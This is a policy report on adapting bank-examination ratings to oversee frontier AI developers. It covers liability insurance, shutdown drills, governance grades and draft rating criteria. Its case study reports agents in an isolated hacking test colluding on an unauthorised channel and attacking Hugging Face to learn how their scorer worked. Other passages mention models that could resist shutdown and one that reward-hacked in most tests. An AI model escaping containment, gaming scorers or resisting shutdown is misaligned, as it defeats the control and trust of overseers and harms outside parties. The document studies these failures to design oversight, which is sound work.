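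Insurance could cover moderate harm. An executive at the insurance broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. Insurers cannot price a fault in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists conditions that make a risk insurable, including independent losses and a limit on the largest possible loss. A catastrophic fault in a widely used model would meet neither. Anthropic warned investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It added that it might not find cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO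 de Anthropic* (2026).

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that private insurers could bear catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. For larger ones, it suggests exploring a mutual owned by the developers, bonds whose buyers lose money if a catastrophe happens, and a government backstop. One precedent is the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents, under which ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage, the nuclear companies together cover about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. Many of the report's contributors work for insurers or brokers, which would profit from a larger market, but they openly acknowledge the limits of what that market can cover.

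Insurance matters only if victims can make a developer pay. Trout (2024) proposed in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that developers carry compulsory insurance against catastrophic harm. Their liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove carelessness; exclusive, so nobody else in the supply chain could be sued; and limited to a maximum sum. Grande (2026) reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* that a House Democrat put forward a draft bill in October 2026 to make it easier to sue developers. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that under nuclear law, which also limits liability, victims receive money quickly but the limit does nothing to reduce the harm.

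### What a balance sheet cannot cover

Bank capital works because the loss and the protection are both in dollars, and because the bank's creditors can lose only what the bank owes them. Alder Ford has $76 million of capital and owes roughly $724 million. If it loses $50 million on its loans, its depositors lose nothing. If it loses $100 million, its creditors and the insurance fund are $24 million short. Even if all its assets became worthless, the creditors and the fund could lose no more than $724 million, and the FDIC could close the bank and pay its insured depositors. Banking crises also hurt people who never dealt with the failed banks, so capital doesn't cover all the harm from a failure. But it covers the bank's first losses, and examiners can estimate how large those might be.

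The harm from a model has no such limit. Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States alone at more than $10 trillion. If a model helped someone cause a pandemic of that size, Anthropic's cash and short-term investments would cover about 1.3% of the losses, and money could not undo the deaths. Closing the developer might not end the harm either, because other people could keep running the model if the developer had published its weights or a thief had copied them.

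A firm that can't pay for all the harm it might cause also has too little reason to prevent it, which economists call judgment-proofness. Suppose a model creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $10 trillion disaster, an expected harm of $10 billion a year. A developer that considered only its $131.7 billion of liquid assets would expect to lose $132 million a year. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites research showing that owners also fear losing future profits. Some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to 24 Chasa, so its owners would expect to lose up to $1.5 billion a year, compared with the $10 billion of expected harm.

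Requiring insurance may therefore do more than requiring a minimum level of assets. An insurer wants fewer claims and doesn't care which developer gets the most customers, so it may insist on a minimum standard of safety. But according to the same study, insurers seldom cooperate to pay for safety research. A supervisor could reasonably require every developer to have cover for, say, a $1 billion incident. It shouldn't grade developers on their wealth, because the best grade would go to the richest developer, whose models probably reach the most people.

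### Capital as a margin of safety

Mehta proposes a counterpart to capital that does not depend on money. Under Basel III, the international standards for bank capital, a bank with riskier assets must hold more capital. Mehta would make a developer with riskier internal models accept stronger controls, such as isolating them from networks, deploying them more slowly and commissioning more independent audits. The size of this "buffer" would depend partly on two measures of testing. A robustness score would record how consistently a model behaves safely when testers try to trick it or give it long tasks. The other measure counts the hours experts have spent attacking the model, weighted by their independence and access:

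weighted hours = sum of (hours × independence × access)

Mehta uses placeholder weights of 1 for full access to a model's internals and 0.2 for an outside user's ordinary access. Suppose outsiders spend 1,000 hours with ordinary access, and the developer's own team, whose independence weight is 0.3, spends 2,000 hours with full access. The total is 200 + 600, or 800 weighted hours. Giving the outsiders full access would raise the total to 1,600 with no additional testing.

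Because hours of testing do not show whether the safeguards held, a supervisor could also divide the time testers needed to defeat the safeguards by the time a serious attacker could plausibly spend. If testers needed 300 hours and an attacker could spend 100, the margin is 3.

A margin of this kind makes harm less likely, whereas capital covers losses that have already happened. The margin can also disappear without the developer noticing. A loan loss reduces a bank's capital by a known amount, which auditors can check because a bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital. Mehta concedes that AI capability has no such accounting identity. If someone finds a way to defeat the safeguards in two hours, the margin falls from 3 to 0.02, but the developer's records still show 3. The measure is useful for grading safeguards, but calling it capital would suggest protection it does not give.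 Mehta acknowledges that ratios borrowed from banking could create false assurance and wants pilot exercises to test them.

### Asset quality and the hazards of models

An AI examiner could review a developer's models much as bank examiners review loan files, checking what each one can do, who can use it and what restrains it. Alder Ford's examiners have to sample its loans, but a developer probably has few enough important models for a team to review them all. The review should include unreleased models, because Mehta notes that the most capable versions often run inside the company first, where regulation is weakest.

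To compare models, Mehta multiplies three numbers: the computing power used in training, the model's autonomy and its reach into other systems. Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level any developer has achieved. Suppose two models each used 100 units of computing power. A public assistant with autonomy of 0.5 and reach of 0.8 scores 40, while a research agent with autonomy of 1 and reach of 0.02 scores 2. If connecting the agent to the developer's main code raises its reach to 0.2, its score rises to 20. Mehta sets a minimum reach for highly capable models so that they never look harmless just because they are isolated.

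Mehta chose the relative scale so that scores would move with the industry, but this makes it a poor way to grade one developer. If a competitor releases an assistant twice as autonomous as any before it, the public assistant's autonomy falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and its score halves, although the model hasn't changed. Examiners would do better with fixed descriptions of each level, which would also make the scores harder to manipulate. Banks that calculate their own risk weights have chosen favourable assumptions, so the latest Basel rules don't let their total risk-weighted assets fall below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. Mehta suggests standard tables and third-party audits to prevent similar manipulation.

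The comparison with loans fails in two ways. First, Alder Ford can lose at most $9 million on the owner of the office buildings, and most of its other borrowers would keep paying. A fault in a model affects all its users at once, and according to Trout and colleagues, more than 80% of business deployments depend on three providers. Second, a bad loan has no upside, whereas the ability that makes a model dangerous can also make it valuable. The same report describes Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026 because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws. With its help, Mozilla released 423 security fixes for the Firefox browser that month, compared with 258 in all of 2025. A high hazard grade should therefore determine how strong the safeguards must be, and shouldn't count as a fault.

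### Earnings and the pressure to release

A supervisor could use an AI developer's ordinary accounts to find out where its profits come from and whether they will last, as examiners do for a bank. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but most of it came from a rise in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares. In the second quarter it made an operating profit of $1 billion on revenue of $11.6 billion. An examiner who looked only at the net loss would misjudge the business, as would one who assessed Alder Ford without considering the sale of the branch building.

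Revenue can pay for safety work, but a developer that needs more revenue may also cut testing short. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to owe SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it is available, which should happen in December. That is about $9.3 billion a quarter, or 55% of the third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion that thezvi cites. Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use. Anthropic warned that slower growth could strain its liquidity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

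*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes an economic model of how such pressure affects care. If a firm is more likely to fail from poor profits than from an accident, it spends too little on preventing accidents, even less than judgment-proofness alone would predict. If an accident is the greater threat, the firm may spend more than it needs to. The model assumes that safety only adds costs, which fits harm to outsiders better than harm to customers, who may pay more for a safer product. Nobody has tested it on AI developers, but it suggests that examiners could ask whether missed payments or a disaster would be more likely to ruin the company.

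Examiners could also check whether safety work keeps pace with sales. Anthropic's first-half revenue grew fourteenfold in a year. If a developer's revenue grew that fast while its testing budget only doubled, examiners would have reason to ask whether its testers could still do their job. Examiners would have to define safety work themselves, since a developer could relabel ordinary engineering as safety work. They can use weak earnings as a warning, but they can't infer from strong earnings that a developer is careful.

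### Liquidity and the speed of a shutdown

The counterpart of a bank's ability to pay out deposits at short notice is a developer's ability to withdraw a model, revoke a customer's access or halt a training run before harm spreads, without hurting the people who rely on the model. Attacks can be fast. Trout and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that broke into an AI platform at the consulting firm McKinsey and gained control of its database within two hours. Officials can't act that quickly. Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, as Baker Botts describes it, outside evaluators would have up to 72 hours to report an imminent danger, and only a federal judge could then order the model halted, at the Commerce Department's request. A developer's ability to stop a model would therefore be the main protection in the first hours.

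An examiner could measure shutdown speed with a timed drill, ordering a harmless test model withdrawn and recording when the last request fails on each route to it. Each route should be timed because a developer doesn't control all of them. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through the cloud platforms of Amazon and Google, according to 24 Chasa. If a developer could close its own service in 20 minutes but needed nine hours to close a partner's, its result should be nine hours, because an attacker could switch to the slower route. The developer should also show which customers would lose service and what they could use instead. Debevoise notes that the May 2026 CAMELS proposal expressly added planning for a funding emergency to the liquidity component, and a shutdown plan would be the equivalent. Mehta recommends such plans, modelled on the "living wills" that large banks write for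 their own failure.

A developer's finances also affect its ability to withdraw its models. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $183 million a day in revenue, so withdrawing every model for two weeks would cost it roughly $2.6 billion. It could afford that, since the loss equals about 2% of its cash and short-term investments in June. A developer with six weeks of cash might not be able to, even with good technical controls.

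No central bank can help a developer that fails to stop a model in time. Examiners also learn nothing from a drill about published or stolen weights, which the developer cannot withdraw. Unlike money, a model may interfere with attempts to stop it. Anthropic told investors that models could "resist shutdown", CBS News reports. Examiners should therefore run some drills while autonomous agents are working.

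### Sensitivity to a jump in capability or a rival's release

For an AI developer, the counterpart of a sudden rise in interest rates is a jump in capability. An examiner would ask whether the developer's safeguards would still work if its next model were much more capable. Trout and colleagues write that the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow about eightfold between yearly examinations. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News) reports that Anthropic acknowledged progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

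A developer often has an unreleased model that is more capable than its public ones, so examiners could run the existing safeguards on that model and record which fail. Examiners should set the test conditions themselves, because a developer could choose a conveniently small jump in capability, much as Silicon Valley Bank reduced its measured interest-rate risk by changing an assumption about deposits.

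Competitors are the other source of shocks. According to thezvi, Anthropic told investors that it will not slow down unless the whole industry does. An examiner could compare each developer's planned testing time with its actual testing time. If a developer completed all 30 planned days of testing before each of three launches that didn't follow a rival's, but only 12 before one that did, its testing is sensitive to competition. This would take years to establish at a developer with few launches.

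To address the same danger across the industry, Mehta proposes tightening controls whenever a "capability surge index" rises quickly and relaxing them when progress slows. The index depends mainly on the scores for computing power, autonomy and reach, so it has the same weakness as their relative scale. If every leading model became twice as autonomous at once, each would still score 1 for autonomy. Mehta supplements the index with benchmark results and dangerous-capability tests, which should catch such a change. Mehta recognises that developers might also hide progress or rush to finish before the controls tightened.

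Interest rates are public, and a bank can hedge against changes in them, but a developer can't hedge against a rival's release. The jump in capability may also come from the developer's own model. In that case the developer can postpone the shock by delaying the model, whereas a bank can't delay a rise in interest rates.

### Which components to copy

| Component | Verdict | What to use at an AI developer | Main limit |
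|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | Transfers, as a warning only | Ordinary accounts, fixed commitments and spending on safety work | Strong profits do not show care |
| Asset quality | Transfers with a new measure | A hazard grade for every important model, released or not | One fault can affect all users at once |
| Liquidity | Transfers with a new measure | Timed drills on every route to a model | Nobody can recall published or stolen weights |
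| Sensitivity to market risk | Transfers with a new measure | Tests of current safeguards on a more capable model; testing time after rivals' releases | No agreed size for the shock |
| Capital | Does not transfer | Compulsory cover for moderate harm, as a minimum requirement without a grade | Harm can exceed any developer's resources |

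## Grading the governance and risk management of an AI developer

Management is the CAMELS component that needs the least change to apply to AI developers, because a board, a chief risk officer and an internal auditor do much the same job there as at a bank. No government is known to grade management at AI developers. Several groups of researchers have graded parts of it from public documents, and their results give some idea of how much more an examiner could learn with access to internal information.

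### Seven things to examine

| Area | What an outsider can see | What an examiner inside could check |
|---|---|---|
| Board oversight | Directors' names and committee charters | Whether directors heard bad news before a release, and what they did about it |
| Power to stop a release | The decision-maker's title, if the developer gives one | Whether anyone has used the power, and what happened next |
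| Independence of the risk function | Reporting lines, if the developer publishes them | Who sets the risk staff's pay, and how often executives overrule them |
| Internal audit | Whether the safety framework mentions it | The audits themselves, and how many faults managers have left open |
| Security | Certificates and known breaches | Results of practice break-ins, including at internal test systems |
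| Incident handling | Incidents that the developer or a victim discloses | Logs, near misses and the time staff took to react |
| Following the safety framework | The text, and any report released with a model | Whether each promised step happened, and when |

The power to block a release shows why the last column matters. Suppose a developer's framework gives its risk officer this power, but she has never used it. Perhaps every model was ready, or perhaps she knows that the chief executive would overrule her. An examiner can look for the reason in her emails from the week before each launch, which an outsider can't read.

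Security may deserve its own grade. If so, the management grade should cover only whether managers knew about a security weakness and how quickly they fixed it. Otherwise one fault would count twice, as bankers complain it does under CAMELS.

### Grades based on public documents

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score any developer earned on each criterion would reach 51%.

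That figure is probably a little too high, because taking the highest of twelve scores on every criterion also picks up any that the graders set too high. But the gap is large, and it is largest in governance, where a developer that matched the highest score on every criterion would earn 75% and the median developer earns 20%. Only Anthropic's framework describes anything like an executive risk officer. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero for involving internal audit, and the frameworks often don't make clear who makes the final decision or has a veto. Most developers write that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, or will take them "as appropriate", which would make it hard for an examiner to find them in breach.

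Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may not do what its documents promise, that scoring involved judgement, and that they checked whether commitments were present but not how good they were. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, offers a way to grade quality. It has seven criteria, made more concrete by 21 indicators, and six grades from A to F. Under "credibility", graders ask whether evidence supports the claim that the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it. Under "robustness", they ask whether it would still work if a test or safeguard failed, and they look for safety margins, overlapping safeguards and stress tests. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung expect consistent grading to be difficult, because many criteria are hard to measure and graders may struggle to tell the six grades apart. They also gave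 every criterion the same weight, although they doubt that all seven matter equally.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of documents. The institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Only four of the indicators are in the governance and accountability domain.

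| Company | Overall | Score | Governance and accountability | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C- | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

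The experts used public material and a voluntary company survey, which five companies answered for the first time in the winter 2025 edition (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). Since then, the overall grades of four of that edition's eight companies have fallen, and only Meta's has risen. The reviewers particularly criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping their pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. Axios concluded in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

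### How far the graders agree

Both sets of graders ranked Anthropic first and found most of the industry weak on governance. Their agreement doesn't rule out a shared mistake, because they had to rely largely on the same public documents, and Stelling and colleagues already knew the institute's earlier index.

The two assessments disagree about the level of the grades. The institute's panel gave Anthropic's framework a B-, while Stelling and colleagues gave it 34%, a clear fail in an American school. They could both be right, because Stelling and colleagues measured the document against what they would expect in industries with decades of practice, and the panel may have been grading partly against other AI companies. A supervisor would have to choose a standard before grading anybody, since a scale relative to competitors would give some developer a good grade even if all of them were careless.

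Small differences also matter near a boundary. A C+ starts at 2.3 on the index's scale, and OpenAI missed it by 0.02, losing the grade it had held in the winter. If all seven reviewers count equally, OpenAI would have gained about 0.04 and kept its C+ had one reviewer marked it a third of a letter higher throughout. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04, and xAI missed a passing grade by 0.05.

Models from a company with a single governance grade can perform very differently in safety tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, published in December 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the hardest model to manipulate with hidden instructions, which succeeded 2.3% of the time. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8% of the tests for "reward hacking", meaning that it exploited a loophole to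 score well without doing the task. The tracker and the index measure different things, so this does not discredit either, but a customer would learn very little about a particular model from Google DeepMind's C.

### What an examiner inside would add

The AI policy writer Anton Leicht wants permanent oversight of each developer as a whole, with a few people from an outside organisation able to follow the company's internal chat, look through its logs and talk to its executives at any time. He argues that many of the worst risks come from decisions about how to set up a training run, which staff make long before there is a product to test. He also complains that when developers invite investigators in after an incident, they give them six days, and that companies answer lawmakers' letters with statements their own employees soon disown.

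Leicht does not propose a grade, but this kind of access would supply most of the evidence for one. An examiner could list every step that the framework required in the past year and mark which ones the developer completed before the release they were supposed to precede. If 20 steps were due and the developer completed 14 on time, two late and four not at all, the examiner would learn more from that record than from reading the framework. Interviews could then show why the developer never completed the four.

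Grading might make this access less useful. Leicht expects that if officials from the National Security Agency joined a safety team's chat channel, the channel would go quiet, and he prefers evaluators whom the staff already trust. Staff might also say little to an evaluator who could lower the company's grade. Bank supervisors accept some loss of candour because they can demand documents, and an AI supervisor could do the same. It could also have one team collect the evidence and another assign the grade, though staff would soon work out that their remarks were reaching the graders. Leicht concedes that evaluators may become too friendly with staff over time, and he suggests rotating them.

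*AI #197* (thezvi) reports that OpenAI has agreed to allow embedded evaluators in some form. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

In November, the OCC (2026), a bank supervisor, issued its examiners a guide to judging controls over autonomous AI, but only at banks that use it. The guide, which calls AI "super intelligence", has sixteen components, grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, however simple or sophisticated the system is. For example, a basic program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos.

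The guide's most useful part for an AI supervisor concerns human oversight. According to National Law Review, a reviewer may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject or halt an action, and too many approvals can make the review meaningless. An examiner can easily check the workload. A reviewer who approves 400 agent actions in an eight-hour day, for example, has 72 seconds for each. The guide also points examiners towards tested kill switches, limits on what an agent can reach, and systems that keep running while doing the wrong thing. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that a bank may keep a complete inventory of its AI uses, each with a responsible owner, and may document and test its plans for containing and recovering from a failure. An examiner could ask an AI developer for all of this.

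Two parts of the OCC's approach to banks would not carry over to AI developers. First, a bank starts by defining what a system is for, but a developer often does not know what a half-trained model can do, so the examiner would have to start with the model's possible abilities. Second, the OCC's guide is permissive. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that it mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider, and it creates no new requirements. That suits a supervisor who wants examiners to use their judgment, but it gives two examiners little help in reaching the same grade.

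### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test of their hacking ability and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

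The public grades gave no warning of the attack. Axios reported the Future of Life Institute's new index on 7 July, four days before the attack began. The institute's panel had ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment, partly because OpenAI ran a broader set of evaluations. The attack came out of an evaluation, but the panel graded only what OpenAI tested and what it told outsiders, and had no way to see how well the company contained its tests. More testing is normally a good sign, but each test of a dangerous ability is also a chance for something to escape, so an examiner has to grade how safely the tests are run as well as how many there are.

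An examiner who visited in June could have asked when someone who had not built the test environment last tried to break out of it. She could also have asked what alarm would sound if isolated agents began to communicate. They should exchange no messages, so a single message would justify an alarm. Because 11 July was a Saturday, she could have asked who was on duty at weekends with the authority to shut everything down. These questions can all be answered before anything goes wrong, and they cover security, incident handling and the power to stop, three of the areas in the table above.

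This examiner has the benefit of hindsight. A large developer has hundreds of controls, and someone visiting in June would not have known which would fail in July. She might have put test systems last, because no customer uses them and the OCC's guide covers only a bank's normal business activities. But the guide's principle of ranking controls by what could happen if they failed would have led her to put the controls on a test of hundreds of agents chosen for their hacking skill near the top.

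### Whether a materiality threshold would have allowed a downgrade

Suppose the examiner had found in June that nobody had checked the test's isolation since the agents became more capable. Her downgrade would have been hard to defend under an AI rule modelled on the FFIEC's proposed threshold, which generally disregards a weak control until it results in material risk. OpenAI could have replied that no agent had ever escaped from this test and that the missing check was a gap in documentation. If risk counts only once an incident has shown it, she would have had to wait until July to downgrade the company.

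For an AI developer, the threshold would have to refer to harm to other people, because one written in financial terms would fail even on a generous reading. Suppose the yearly chance of a breakout were one in 50 and the damage to outsiders $500 million. The expected loss would be $10 million a year, which a developer with anything like Anthropic's cash would never find material to its own finances.

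The OCC now uses both approaches. Under its rule on matters requiring attention, in effect since 2 November, examiners must look for material financial harm before they order a bank to correct an imprudent practice. The AI guide, issued two days later, lets them rank systems by the consequences of failure without first showing that failure is likely. An examiner could therefore use the guide to discover that nobody can stop a bank's payment agent in time, yet be able only to record an observation. The definition of material harm can also change. Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies* notes that the original proposal did not define the term precisely, which left new agency leaders room to adjust it.

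The threshold for a material weakness can vary by firm. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* reports that the OCC may take enforcement action against a large or complex bank over practices that it would tolerate at a community bank. An AI supervisor could similarly base the test on how hazardous the model is. A weakness would be material if it affected the last barrier between a highly hazardous model and the public, whether or not anything had got through. A control is a last barrier if no other tested control would stop the same harm. Under that rule, the untested isolation would have justified a 3 in June, but a committee's missing minutes would not have.

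Such a rule would probably give most developers a 3 at first, because few of them document any internal audit. The grade would be accurate, and examiners could still separate the companies that were fixing the problem from those that were not, though developers would say that a grade nearly everyone receives is uninformative.

### Draft grades

| Grade | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | Independent staff can stop a release or a training run and have the information to do so. The developer has met every framework commitment that fell due. It has tested every last barrier since its latest major model. |
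| 2 | As for 1, except that some commitments or tests are late. None of them concerns a last barrier, none was due before a release that has already happened, and managers have set a date for each. |
| 3 | A last barrier is untested or has failed a test, or the developer released a model before completing a step its framework required first, or nobody independent can stop a release. Managers have agreed to fix the fault by a set date. |
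| 4 | A fault that fits 3 remains after the agreed date, or managers refuse to fix it, or executives overruled the risk staff on a last barrier without telling the board. |
| 5 | Managers have hidden evidence from the board or from examiners, or they keep running a highly hazardous model that they know they can't contain. |

To test the wording, suppose two examiners, Pereira and Walsh, are rating a developer called Norwell. Norwell's risk officer can delay a release. In March she asked for two more weeks of testing, and the chief executive gave her one and told the board in writing. Norwell took eleven of the framework's twelve steps for the year on time, but the twelfth, an outside security review due before a launch, came eight days after it. An outside team last tried to break out of Norwell's test environment eleven months ago, and Norwell has trained two stronger models since. A filter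 on outgoing traffic might catch an escaping agent, but nobody has tested it. The managers have promised to fix everything by June.

Using the adjectives in the 1996 CAMELS text, Pereira could reasonably call these minor weaknesses that managers are dealing with and give a 2, while Walsh could say that practices need improvement and give a 3. Under the draft, both have to give a 3 because the review was late. They also agree that the chief executive's decision doesn't warrant a 4, since he told the board.

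Without the late review, the two examiners might disagree again. Pereira would like to count the traffic filter as a second barrier, which would leave Norwell with a 2, but under the definition only a tested control counts. Without the word "tested", the examiners would be in the same position as Ortiz and Lund with the office owner's guarantee, each making a sensible guess about protection that nobody had tried. They could still disagree about which models are highly hazardous, what makes a new model "major" and whether a manager who promises a fix while disputing the finding has really agreed to it.

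Both examiners would give Norwell a 3 for the eight-day delay even if the security review found nothing wrong, which is consistent but arguably too harsh. Developers would also learn to commit to less in their frameworks. Several have already weakened theirs without being graded on them, and Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which gives developers another reason to promise less. A supervisor would therefore have to set the minimum contents of a framework, including a named person who can stop a release, before grading developers on whether they follow it.

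A trial could show whether examiners agree more often than luck would produce. The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, compares the share of cases on which two graders agree with the share on which they would agree by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose Pereira and Walsh each grade 40 written case files, both give a 2 to 60% of them and a 3 to the rest, and they agree on 28 files, or 70%. By chance they would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is then 0.18/0.48, or about 0.38, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

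Twelve real developers are too few for such a trial, but a supervisor could write as many case files as it needed, basing some on real incidents with the outcomes removed. Alaga and his co-authors suggest that graders could also meet to discuss their reasons and then revise their grades. That would probably improve the grades, but the trial should use the ones they gave before the meeting, because a confident examiner may persuade the other to agree.

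## What each grade could trigger for an AI developer

A rating of 3 would change nothing at Norwell unless someone could act on it. The agency that rates a bank can also order it to change, but AI developers have so far mostly let in outsiders who can only inspect and report.

### Why a banking scholar rejected the banking precedent

The embedded evaluators in Amodei's September 2026 essay would check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models. He called them the key step because they would let outsiders verify a company's promise to slow AI development. He wanted a slower pace because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months. The Indian Express' *Anthropic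 co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he expects new laws to take time, so he wants companies to set standards voluntarily in the meantime.

CNBC asked Julie Andersen Hill, the law professor who collected the records of banks' appeals, about the comparison with banking. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's report, she said that officials stationed at a large bank can order it to stop an activity, limit its growth, force management changes and, in an extreme case, close it. Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and publish, and she did not see what purpose they would serve without such powers. She thought that if the company chooses its evaluators, controls what they see and may ignore their conclusions, they look much like an internal compliance department.

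Hill is right about the comparison, but evaluators without powers may still be useful. Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the cybersecurity company XBOW and tests unreleased models, told CNBC that his team has no veto. But it can document a risk the developer missed, which forces an informed decision before release. That helps when managers don't know about a danger, but does little when they know and want to release the model anyway. INPO had this problem at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, where years of its criticism achieved little until the NRC ordered a shutdown.

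Hill's other objection also applies to plans for a stronger supervisor. Frontier AI has no body of rules that defines what a company may not do, how much discretion an evaluator has or what happens after a serious finding. She doesn't think it would work to let supervisors act without such standards. By that argument, even if METR gained the power to stop a training run, someone would have to write down the grounds for using it first.

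### What developers have arranged since September

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-level access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted content.

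METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is creating two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need its permission to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. CNA also relays a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to admit evaluators with the same kind of access.

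Anthropic compares the METR arrangement to the permanent inspectors at large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs calls the arrangement a pilot in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He says six people cannot audit a frontier developer because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Six people could still check whether a developer completed each step in its framework before each release, which is much of what the draft grades require, but they could not also test every safeguard.

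The arrangement includes no grade, and Anthropic decides what to do about each finding. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation: requirements for risk assessment, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators; "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development; and a wider pacing of the frontier. Speed limits would restrict how a developer builds its models, whereas most earlier proposals concerned what it may release.

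### Who has legal power over developers now

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the duties that the EU's AI Act places on providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the provider withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't grade providers or let the Commission change their management. It covers models that a company puts on the EU market, so the Commission's power over a model still in training is less clear.

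New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises New York's banks. But the office cannot block a release, and fines are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The maximum European fine for that developer would be $1.5 billion.

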